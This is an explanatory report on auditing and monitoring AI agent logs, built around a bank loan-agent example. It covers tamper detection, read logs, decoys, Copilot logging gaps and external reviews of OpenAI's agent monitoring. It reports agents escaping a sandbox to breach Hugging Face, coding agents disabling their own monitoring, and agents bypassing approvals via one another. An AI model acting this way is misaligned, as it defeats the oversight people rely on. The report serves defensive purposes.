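| Gateway only | 1 | The call ran past midnight and the agent's log has it under Tuesday |
| Gateway only | 2 | None found |
| Agent's log only | 1 | The gateway was restarting, and the harness recorded an error |
| Agent's log only | 1 | None found, and the harness recorded a successful reply |

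The bank now has three calls to investigate. The two unexplained calls in the gateway's log are credit queries. The harness may have failed to record them, somebody may have deleted the records, or somebody else may have used the agent's access. The bank could ask the credit bureau whether it received the queries, but confirming that wouldn't establish who sent them.

A call that appears in the agent's log but not in the gateway's may be more worrying. If the agent received a reply to a call that never passed through the gateway, it has another route to the outside world, and the gateway's log may be missing many more calls. Alternatively, the harness may have recorded a call that never took place.

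If the bank had compared only the totals, an intruder could have avoided detection by inserting a false record for each one he deleted. Matching individual calls prevents this if each call has a unique ID. The gateway should assign the IDs, because a compromised harness could give two calls the same one.

The bank should also compare the contents of the 994 matching calls. A harness that sent the wrong date of birth but recorded the right one would produce two records with the same number but different contents. A program can check for this by comparing hashes, as long as both systems write the data in the same format.

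A third system should compare the two logs, and the logs should have different administrators, because someone who could edit both could make them agree. The comparison can't find a call missing from both logs, such as one that bypassed the gateway and that the harness didn't record.

### How many records to check by hand

Programs can compare millions of hashes, but only a person can reliably judge whether record 2 matches the payslips the applicant sent in, or phone the credit bureau about a query. The bank can do checks like these on a random sample of records.

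If someone has altered a fraction p of the records, a randomly chosen record has a chance of 1 − p of being unaltered. The chance that all n records in a sample are unaltered is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 0.5% of records altered and a sample of 600, this gives 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample needed for a 95% chance grows quickly as tampering becomes rarer:

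| Share of records altered | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the log barely matters if the log is much larger than the sample. A sample of 600 records works about as well for a log of 10 million records as for one of 100,000.

The formula assumes that the auditor always recognises an altered record. If she misses half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 600 falls to about 78%. The formula also assumes that nobody can predict the sample. An administrator who knew which 600 records the auditor would pick could restore those and leave the rest falsified.

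If 0.5% or more of the records in a log were altered, an auditor who sampled 600 of them would have at most a 5% chance of finding no altered records. Even so, finding none doesn't prove that the log is untouched.

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification, such as a harness that regularly records the wrong model version, but it is likely to miss a single altered record. If the engineer edited only record 3 in a log of 100,000, a sample of 600 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. The bank should therefore also check every record that somebody had a particular reason to change, such as those connected to complaints, lawsuits and late approvals.

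Sampling from the agent's log can't reveal missing records, because they aren't there to be sampled. To look for them, the auditor has to pick calls from the gateway's log and search for each one in the agent's log.

### The Copilot gap

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, left file accesses out of the audit record. When Copilot opens a file to answer a user's question, the audit record of that conversation should list the file. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who worked at the security company Pistachio, found that the file was sometimes missing. He noticed this by chance while testing a product that used the audit log, according to his own account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

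Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish his findings from the 18th.

He then learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The fault had therefore existed for about a year, and anyone who had heard the talk could have known about it.

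Microsoft did not assign the flaw a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities) and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. It first said that customers didn't need to act because the fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that this contradicted the company's published policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the Microsoft Security Response Center had promised CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then said that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical".

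The second reason fits the policy, as Korman concedes, but his objection to the silence is still a good one. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft Security Response Center quotes in its post, encourage disclosure when other parties need to assess the risk. Customers needed to do so because the automatic fix could correct only future records. A company investigating a leak from the spring of 2025 might search the Copilot records, find no mention of the stolen file, and wrongly clear an employee.

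Microsoft doesn't appear to have published its own account, so its reasons are known mainly through Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* relies solely on his post and describes the fault and Microsoft's response as alleged. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) provides some independent evidence that the fix works. It reports a test that August in which Copilot summarised a file and the audit record included the file's details, as it should. This single test is encouraging but doesn't rule out other gaps.

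Most of the usual alarms would have missed this fault. Nobody had changed a setting or deleted anything, and the incomplete log could have passed every hash check because the file's name had never been in it. A planted test could have exposed the gap, and Korman's product test was roughly such a test. Comparing the log with an independent record of which files Copilot had opened could also have exposed it, if the customer had one.

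A few weeks later another company, Datadog, found a similar gap by testing Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes how researchers created an agent, changed its settings, and compared the audit log with the events Microsoft said it recorded. They waited 24 hours in case some records were late, but four kinds of event never appeared.

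The unlogged events included changes to an agent's login requirement and to its conversation logging setting. Somebody could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log, and a monitor that relied on those events would have missed both changes.

Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. By mid-November the same two events were missing again. In March 2026 they were still appearing only intermittently, if at all, and Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A customer who had tested only in October would have kept trusting the log, so operators should keep running planted tests after a fix has passed.

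## How can improper reading of audit records be detected?

When the clerk at another branch opened record 2 to find out what his neighbour earned, he changed nothing in the loan log, so the hashes, signatures and numbering all still match. An auditor who compares the log with last week's backup will get the same result whether nobody has opened it since or somebody has downloaded all of it. The bank can detect a read only if another system recorded it at the time.

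### A log of who read the log

To record reads, the bank has to put the loan log behind a program that handles every request to see it and records each request before showing anything. This *read log* covers only what passes through the program. An administrator who opens the database files directly, or restores a backup onto his own laptop, will not appear in it. Neither will the staff of a cloud company that stores the log, unless the company records their access too. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government panel's account of a large email theft, recommends that cloud companies give customers a record of all access to their data, including the company's own.

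For each read, the program should record at least four things:

| Field | Entry for the clerk | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who | His own account and the computer he used | If staff share an account, nobody can tell which of them read the record |
| Which records | Record 2 of the applicant's run | An entry that reads only "searched the log" doesn't show whose payslips he saw |
| When | 13:12 on the day after the refusal | An investigator can check whether he was at work and what he was working on |
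| Stated purpose | "Customer query" | An investigator can compare it with other evidence |

A search results page can display parts of many records that the user never opens, so the read log should list the records each search returned as well as the search terms.

A read log must also be searchable both by user and by the person a record is about. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges*, a survey of security in health-record systems, describes a specification that requires an audit trail to show which patients' records a given user opened, and which users opened a given patient's record. The bank would use the first search to investigate the clerk, and the second if the applicant complained that her neighbours knew her salary.

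Purpose is the field most often missing. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied a hospital system whose log recorded the time, user, patient and action, but not the reason. They note that requiring doctors to type a reason for every access would be a large burden. Staff can also lie about their reasons, but the bank can check the clerk's claim of a "customer query", and it counts against him if his branch has no record of the applicant calling.

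Someone other than the loan log's administrators should keep the read log, because the administrators could otherwise delete entries about themselves. The read log should identify records by number and not copy their contents, so that people can't use it to snoop on those contents.

### What a reader can find in an AI log

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. According to CPO Magazine, the entries went back to 6 January and the chats were in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could presumably have changed the logs as well as read them. Wiz found the database through ordinary scanning of DeepSeek's public web addresses, so others may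 have found it earlier. DeepSeek secured it promptly once Wiz reported the problem.

A reader who finds a working secret key in the log can use it to enter other systems, which makes this kind of leak worse than a loss of privacy. Logs can also reveal how an organisation supervises its AI. If the bank's log shows that the agent's decisions get a second check only above £20,000, a fraudster can avoid the check by applying for £19,500. An agent that could read the log might also learn which of its actions set off alarms.

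Similar exposures have continued in 2026. In January researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 transcripts of children talking to stuffed animals made by the company Bondu, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that an independent researcher said he could access roughly 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. He checked a sample of more than a million messages to confirm the scale.

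The exposure at 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models, also included business records. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates, along with companies' documents and transcripts from their customer-support chatbots. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* says that Cybernews found the files in early August and that 302.ai closed access about a month later.

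Bondu said it found no evidence of misuse by anyone except the researchers, and Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the 302.ai files. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone had been recording reads. If Bondu had a complete read log showing only the researchers' visits, that would be strong evidence that nobody else had read the records, but a company with no read log would have no evidence of misuse even if many strangers had copied everything.

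A read log can't help detect improper reading that the system permits by design. In July 2026, Reddit users found hundreds of conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot through ordinary search engines. Tech Digest's *Private Anthropic Claude chatbot logs found online* (2026) explains that the people who had those conversations had created links to share them. The sharing feature made clear that anyone with the link could view the page, but not that search engines might list the page if somebody posted the link elsewhere. Anthropic's systems were permitted to show those pages to every visitor, so a read log would have shown only permitted reads.

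### Looking for a reason

Once the bank has a read log, it must pick out the improper reads. Hospitals have worked on this problem longer than AI companies have. They let many staff open any patient's record, since a patient could die if a doctor were wrongly blocked, and they rely on the log to discourage snooping.

The simplest method is to check each access against a list of suspicious relationships. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff records with the access log to find employees who opened the file of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. A bank that compared home addresses this way would catch the clerk, but it would also raise an alarm whenever an employee in a small town served somebody from her own street. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record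 Systems*, note that such rules seem logical but that researchers have done little to test whether they work.

Fabbri and LeFevre approach the problem from the other side, by looking for a legitimate reason for each access and leaving only the unexplained ones for people to review. Suppose Dr Dave opens Alice's record. Their software starts from Alice and searches the hospital's other data for a path that leads back to Dr Dave:

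1. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the path is complete, and the software can give the appointment as the reason.
2. If her appointment is with Dr Mike, the software checks whether Dr Mike and Dr Dave work together. If they do, that is the reason.
3. If no path leads to Dr Dave, the access stays unexplained. An appointment with a doctor unconnected to him doesn't count.

An administrator can write general forms of these paths by hand, or the software can search for forms that explain at least 1% of accesses. The software found 277 such forms in six days of data, and a person could review them before using them.

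The test data came from the University of Michigan Health System and covered one week, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The hospital's data often didn't show who worked with whom, so the software inferred teams from which users opened the same patients' records. One of the inferred teams clearly matched the cancer centre. The results depended heavily on which accesses the team counted:

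| Accesses | Reasons allowed | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, whole week | Direct link to the reader, or a repeat access | 90% |
| All, seventh day | The same, plus links through inferred teams | Over 94% |
| First accesses, whole week | Appointment, visit or document involving the reader | 11% |
| First accesses, seventh day | Direct links, including test, medication and X-ray records | 34% |
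| First accesses, seventh day | Longer paths through inferred teams | 73% |

A first access is the first time in the data that a user opens a particular patient's record. The headline figure of 94% is much higher than 73% because most accesses in the log were repeats, and the software counts a user's earlier access to a record as a reason for a later one. Under that rule, the clerk's first look at his neighbour's payslips would justify his second. A bank could fix this by accepting a repeat only if the first access had its own reason.

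The study also did not test the software on real snooping. Fabbri and LeFevre made fake accesses by pairing users and patients at random, then checked how many the software wrongly explained. Only about 3 in 10,000 possible user-patient pairs appeared in the real log, so a random pair rarely resembles a real one. Even so, in one setting that used all the data and the inferred teams, about a third of the accesses that the software explained were fakes. Real snoops tend to choose people they know, and the software would easily explain a nurse's access to the file of a colleague under treatment in her own department.

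*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), by the same two researchers, finds further reasons for accesses by adding data on patients' diagnoses. Fabbri later helped turn the method into a product, which Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) says filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. That figure is a sales claim, and it doesn't show how many of the accesses filtered out were improper.

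*Anomaly detection* needs less information about the reasons for access. The software learns normal reading patterns and reports departures from them. Fabbri and LeFevre describe a system by Chen and colleagues, tested on a real hospital's log, which compares each user with others who open similar records. It can detect an employee who has begun reading widely outside her usual work. It is less suited to catching an otherwise well-behaved employee who looks up one celebrity, as hospital staff did with Britney Spears in 2008, because a single odd access barely changes the employee's overall pattern. The reasons for suspicion are also not clear from the output, which makes it harder for an investigator to check.

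There is little evidence that anomaly detection works in practice. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, which uses a neural network to detect anomalies, says that tests on real audit logs are rare. Artificial logs contain only the kinds of snooping their makers thought of, so a method that scores well on them may not do as well in a real hospital.

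### From patients' files to AI logs

A bank's loan log is fairly similar to a hospital's records. The bank knows which officer handles each application, which auditor has which sample and which complaints are open, and any of these can explain why someone read a record. The clerk has no link to the applicant, so his read would stand out.

Explanation-based auditing fits other AI logs less well. A chatbot company's staff have no appointments with users, and the main legitimate reasons to open a private conversation are probably a support request, a report of abuse or an investigation of a fault. If the company requires a ticket for each of these, the method could work better than it did in the hospital, because there are fewer reasons to search for. However, an engineer looking for the cause of an error may search every conversation from the past hour. His ticket explains the search, but it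 would explain reading a celebrity's conversation just as well. The company could limit this by checking how many records he opened and whether they contained the error.

Many readers of AI logs are programs, including other AI systems that check transcripts for misbehaviour. Such a program may read every record every day, so someone who stole its password could copy the whole log without seeming unusual. Its reads should come from one known machine and match a scheduled job.

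People can also help detect improper reading of their own records. Fabbri and LeFevre propose showing patients a list of who opened their records and the reason for each access, and some laws give people a right to part of this information. The applicant would recognise her neighbour's name, whereas the bank's software would need both addresses to find the connection.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

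In the Michigan log, 6% of an average day's accesses would be nearly 39,000, far too many for people to investigate. Most would have a good reason that the hospital's data did not show. This difficulty, known as the *base-rate problem*, affects every method of detecting rare events.

Suppose that people and programs read the bank's records 100,000 times a day and that 10 of those reads are improper. The bank buys software that detects 90% of improper reads and raises a false alarm on only 1% of proper ones:

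| | Reads | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper | 10 | 9 |
| Proper | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,009 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real, although the software is right about 99% of the time. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the bank needs 21 full-time investigators. In practice it would assign two or three, who would soon learn that alerts are nearly always false and start closing them unread.

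Making the software more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught all 10 improper reads, the bank would have 10 real alerts among about 1,010. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.1%, the bank would get about 109 alerts, and 1 in 12 would be real. At 0.01%, it would get about 19, and nearly half would be real.

Combining two methods can reduce the number of alerts. Suppose the bank first removes every read that has a recorded reason, which eliminates 94% of the proper reads and, by mistake, 2 of the 10 improper ones. The software then examines the remaining 6,000 or so and raises about 67 alerts, of which 7 are real. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because reads without a recorded reason tend to be unusual in other ways, so their false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%. But even 200 alerts would be far fewer than 1,009.

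### The alert that exposed the Exchange Online intrusion

In 2023 a read log exposed a major email theft. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens. The key and a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the group open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The group accessed the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

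The forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks, so the intruders looked like legitimate users. They also sometimes connected from places near their targets, probably to blend in. But Exchange Online can record each mailbox access in a log called MailItemsAccessed, and the State Department had written an alert rule, known to staff as "Big Yellow Taxi", for that log. On 15 June the department's security team noticed odd access to its mail systems, and the next day the rule raised several alerts.

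The team could easily have dismissed the alerts because, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the activity could have passed for normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the matter as moderate but investigated it anyway and contacted Microsoft that same day. The read log showed that someone was reading the mail, but not how they had gained access. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or taken over a device, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June, ten days after the team contacted it.

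The State Department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. Customers without that licence could not see MailItemsAccessed, so they could not have written the same rule. Microsoft did not itself detect the theft, and it had to tell the other 21 organisations that they were victims. The board concluded that cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs.

Old logs were missing as well. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. Microsoft also lacked the records to establish how or when the group stole the key. The board recommended that customers get at least six months of access logs by default, and that logs for systems holding signing keys be kept for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires.

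### Records that nobody should open

A *decoy record* is a false record that no one has a legitimate reason to read. The bank could add a loan application from an invented footballer, with payslips and a refusal, and set an alert to go off when anyone opens it. No employee handles the application and no customer will call about it, so the alert is much more likely to indicate improper reading than one from software that assesses reads of real records.

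Decoys are good for catching people who open many records. If someone opens records at random, their chance of opening a decoy follows the same formula as an auditor's chance of finding an altered record in a random sample. With 100 decoys among 100,000 records, an employee who browses 50 records has a 5% chance of opening a decoy, while a thief who copies 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. The clerk has almost no chance of being caught, because he wants one particular person's payslips and will never see the footballer's. A decoy has to look interesting to attract curious employees, but they may suspect a trap if it looks too interesting.

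Backup programs, search tools and automated checks also open every record, so the bank must exclude their scheduled reads from the alarm. It must monitor those programs separately, since an intruder who controls one can read decoys without setting off the alarm. The bank also needs a well-protected list of its decoys, to keep invented customers out of its accounts and its reports to the regulator.

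A *decoy credential* can reveal a leak even when the bank has no record of the read. The bank puts a fake password or key that gives access to nothing in a log entry, and sets an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use it. If DeepSeek's database had contained such a key, the alarm would have gone off if a stranger had copied the logs and tried the keys in them, but not if the stranger had only read the chats.

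The Cyber Safety Review Board says that some cloud companies take a related precaution by putting private data into the login tokens they issue. A token without the expected data is probably a forgery. The board cautions that an adversary might notice the data and copy it.

### Reducing what needs watching

The bank can also make improper reads less frequent or less damaging, so that there is less to detect:

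| Measure | What it prevents | What the bank must still watch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading by anyone without the key | Use of the keys | Useless against people who are allowed to use the key |
| Two-person approval | Reading on one person's decision | Approvals given without thought, and pairs who collude | Too slow for routine reads |
| Redaction | Seeing details that the reader doesn't need | Access to the full originals | May remove evidence |

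Encryption helps most when a separate service holds the keys. Someone who copies the database files or a backup then gets unreadable data, and anyone who wants to read a record must ask the key service, which can log the request. Encryption doesn't help if the database decrypts records for anyone who queries it. Using a single key for all the records is also dangerous, as Microsoft's signing key showed in a different setting. If each customer's records have a separate key, a thief would have to make thousands of requests to read every record, which the bank could easily notice.

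Two-person approval would have stopped the clerk, unless a colleague approved his request without asking why. It also records a reason for the access that auditing software can use later. But if each approval took 30 seconds, 100,000 reads a day would take more than 800 hours of work a day, so the bank should reserve two-person approval for unusual requests, such as exporting a month of records. In an emergency, the bank can let an engineer read records before getting approval and have someone review the access the next morning.

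Redaction removes or masks sensitive details. An engineer who wants to know why a tool call failed rarely needs the customer's name or salary. If a masked copy of the log were enough for 95% of the bank's daily reads, only 5,000 would involve full records. Assuming all 10 improper reads were among them, the same detection software would raise about 59 alerts, of which 9 would be real. But the masking has to be thorough, because people reveal so much about themselves in conversation that a transcript can identify someone who never gives her name.

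Passwords and keys should not be in the log, since an auditor needs to know which credential the agent used but not its value. The applicant's date of birth should stay in the original record, because if the bank had removed it from record 4 to protect her privacy, nobody could later discover that the agent had sent the wrong one. The bank should therefore keep a sealed original and give most readers a masked copy. It should also compute the hash from the original and leave the original unchanged, because masking a record after hashing it would look exactly like tampering.

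## How is the monitor itself protected and checked?

Hash checks, heartbeats, decoys and read logs all depend on programs that an administrator could switch off. The *monitor* (all the systems that watch the agent and its log) therefore needs its own protection, and somebody has to keep testing it.

### Six rules and what they cost

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate passwords and administrators | One stolen password or one dishonest employee opens both the agent and its monitor | More staff, slower repairs |
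| One-way transfer of records | An intruder on the agent's machine gets into the monitor and edits stored records | The monitor can't ask for a lost record again |
| No power for the agent to configure its monitor | The agent, or whoever controls it, reduces what the monitor covers | A person has to help set up each new system |
| Two-person approval for changes | One administrator weakens a rule alone | Delay, and approvals that nobody thinks about |
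| Alarms on silence | The monitor stops and nobody notices | False alarms after restarts |
| Regular planted tests | The monitor runs but no longer detects anything | Staff time |

Having separate administrators for the monitor and the system it watches provides less protection if both groups log in through the same staff directory, because whoever runs the directory can reset every password. The monitor therefore needs its own accounts outside that directory.

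The strictest form of one-way transfer uses a *data diode*, a network link with a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the monitor's. Nothing can travel back, so an intruder on the agent's machine can't read the stored records or log in to the monitor, which would require a two-way exchange, but can still send false records. Because the monitor can't confirm receipt, the agent's machine has to number its records and send each one more than once. A cheaper version gives the agent's machine permission to add records to a remote store but not to read, change or delete them.

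The last two rules apply to the monitor as well as the log. The monitor should send its own heartbeat to people who don't run it. Once a week, the bank could put an altered record into a copy of the log and time how long the alarm takes to go off.

OpenAI has run this kind of test using a past incident. In July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their *sandbox*, the restricted area that was supposed to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what it was looking for, so the replay is mainly evidence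 that the system would catch the same thing again. Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### A test of separated duties

Jing built a system with separated duties for an AI agent and measured how well it worked. Four roles stand between the agent and the computer's operating system:

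1. A *planner* drafts each action.
2. A *policy gate* allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses.
3. An *executor*, the only part with the power to act, checks the approval again and carries out the action.
4. An *auditor* reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The software records each decision and execution in a log that Jing calls the ledger. The gate, its rules and the ledger are all outside the area where the agent can write.

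The test had 313 cases: 54 ordinary jobs, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing counted a disguised attack as successful if the system allowed it or asked for approval, on the pessimistic assumption that an agent might approve its own request.

| Protection | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary jobs refused |
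|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox made a large difference and accounts for all the refused jobs. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate sometimes approved work that the sandbox then blocked.

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are almost identical, but the model had predicted that five other attacks would take effect, so the match is partly luck.

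Relying on instructions to the AI worked much worse. Jing told three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to require approval for anything dangerous, and asked them to judge a sample of the cases. About 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks got through, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the models' failures, because the same pessimistic counting treated asking for confirmation as equivalent to going ahead.

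In the main test, which ran one case at a time, the ledger contained every decision and execution. The losses described earlier appeared only when several programs wrote to it at once, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed them. After file locking was added, the ledger lost nothing with up to eight programs writing at once, in five repetitions of each test.

A complete ledger can also become too slow for the gate and the executor, which have to look up approvals in it. At 50,000 entries, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds. Reading the file from the end cut that to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill a ledger to that size within a month or two. As the ledger grows, the gate slows down, which gives operators a reason to bypass it.

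Jing found all four defects in the software by running attacks rather than reviewing the design. In one, an approval covered the description of an action but not the exact file that would run, so someone could change the file after approval. In another, an approval still worked after its first use. The fixes tied each approval to a hash of the file and made the approval expire after one use. The same precautions suit two-person approval of changes to a monitor, since otherwise two people could approve one change and a dishonest administrator could install another.

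Separation of duties also fails if one party can control both sides. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can get round the rule by sending approvals through one another. A second agent from the same team is therefore a poor substitute for a second person.

One of the planted faults silently stopped working after a software change, which lowered a safety score for reasons unrelated to the system's safety. Any test that plants a fault therefore needs to check that the fault occurred.

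The gate and the ledger were on the same computer as the agent. During a test with the sandbox off, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after every case detected the loss, and Jing restored the file, but the accident is a good reason to keep the monitor on another machine.

### Agents that can change their own monitoring

On 3 and 6 October 2026, two AI agents doing internal coding work at OpenAI weakened the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour, according to a company account reported by CNA. OpenAI said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for their actions.

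Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes three remedies. OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. In future, each type of work that its agents do will need a *safety case* for how OpenAI monitors it, and OpenAI intends to shut down automatically any work that fails to meet this rule. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

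The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, and the update gives it more specific instructions. That should help, but the reviewer still has to recognise each harmful change. Automatically terminating any workload that lacks a working monitor doesn't depend on recognising the change or knowing why the agent made it, because removing the monitor only stops the work. However, the program that terminates workloads must then also be out of the agents' reach.

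The bank should not give the loan agent's account permission to change the monitor. This gets harder when agents build and launch software, because each new program needs monitoring and the agent sets it up. The bank could have its launch system attach the monitor automatically, so that the agent doesn't choose whether a program is monitored.

### Where the watching stops

If the monitor needs a monitor, that one needs another, and so on. The series can end with an outside party whose interests differ from the bank's, such as a regulator, an opponent in a lawsuit or a witness that countersigns log heads. Adding layers inside the bank doesn't end it, because every layer answers to the same management. Even if the outsider is no more honest than the bank's staff, the bank would have to hide tampering by persuading someone who gains nothing from hiding it and might lose by it.

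The outsider can have fairly little work to do. A regulator could keep the log heads, receive a copy of every approved change to the monitor, and occasionally submit a fictitious loan application and ask for its six records. The regulator needs evidence that doesn't come through the bank and the freedom to publish what it finds.

A review of OpenAI's monitoring had some of these features. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July.

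The two groups published their findings on 22 October. According to CNA, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They also found several vulnerabilities. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that the estimate covers traffic through one of OpenAI's interfaces, the Responses API, and could be too high or too low. For internal use of Codex, the figure was 99.2%.

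If the estimate is accurate, between 6% and 25% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. The "eligible" traffic may not have been looked at either. At 75% coverage, an agent in the loan log that made 1,000 tool calls a day would make 250 that no alarm could respond to.

OpenAI replied that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and that the findings had helped as it expanded the system. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. According to Business Today, OpenAI says it now monitors all internal Codex use and all training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Those categories differ from those in the estimate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap has closed.

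According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, the reviewers recommend isolating the monitor better from the agents, confirming that monitoring is running, and testing it periodically. These recommendations are close to the rules above. The reviewers also want OpenAI to check agents every few minutes or messages, not only when a task ends.

The public can learn only part of what the reviewers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. METR had more freedom in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't judge whether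 the redacted text would change their view of the findings.

A later arrangement is better in this respect. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. But OpenAI decides whom it lets in, and evaluators who hope to return have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to do so.

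### Stop, or carry on without a record?

The bank also has to decide what the agent should do when logging fails. A system *fails closed* if it stops and *fails open* if it carries on.

Suppose the log server is down for two hours and the agent normally handles 50 applications an hour. If the agent stops, 100 people wait, and some go to another lender. If it carries on, the bank makes 100 decisions that it can't later explain to a customer, a regulator or a court. An intruder can exploit either choice by breaking the log, either to halt the bank's lending if the agent stops or to hide what he does next if it carries on.

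The bank's policy on whether the agent keeps working without a log affects how often failures are deliberate. If stopping costs £2,000 an hour, and 1 failure in 200 is deliberate and conceals £300,000 of damage, then carrying on for an hour costs £1,500 on average, less than stopping. But once intruders learn that the agent keeps working without a log, they have more reason to cause failures. If deliberate failures rise to 1 in 100, carrying on costs £3,000 an hour, more than stopping.

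For most systems it makes sense to let some actions continue during a log outage and pause others. The loan agent could keep collecting documents but hold back its decisions until the log returns. It could also store records on its own machine for a short time, say ten minutes, and then stop. The erased keys described earlier would prevent anyone from altering those records unnoticed. An agent that directs ambulances should probably carry on, because a halt could kill someone. It would need a simple backup recorder and a person supervising it until the main log worked again.

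Whichever option the bank chooses, it should test that choice by breaking the log on purpose. Jing's system was supposed to fail closed, but it did so in only 87.5% of 32 tests with deliberate faults, which included a ledger that the software couldn't write to.

### Log contents as untrusted input

The loan log includes text that outsiders wrote. Record 2 contains documents from the applicant, and record 4 contains a file from the credit bureau. Even if nobody has altered this text, it may be false or written to mislead whoever reviews it.

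A human reviewer might mistake a sentence in an applicant's letter for a note by the bank's staff. The log viewer should therefore mark clearly which fields the bank's systems wrote and which came from outside, and display outside text without acting on anything in it.

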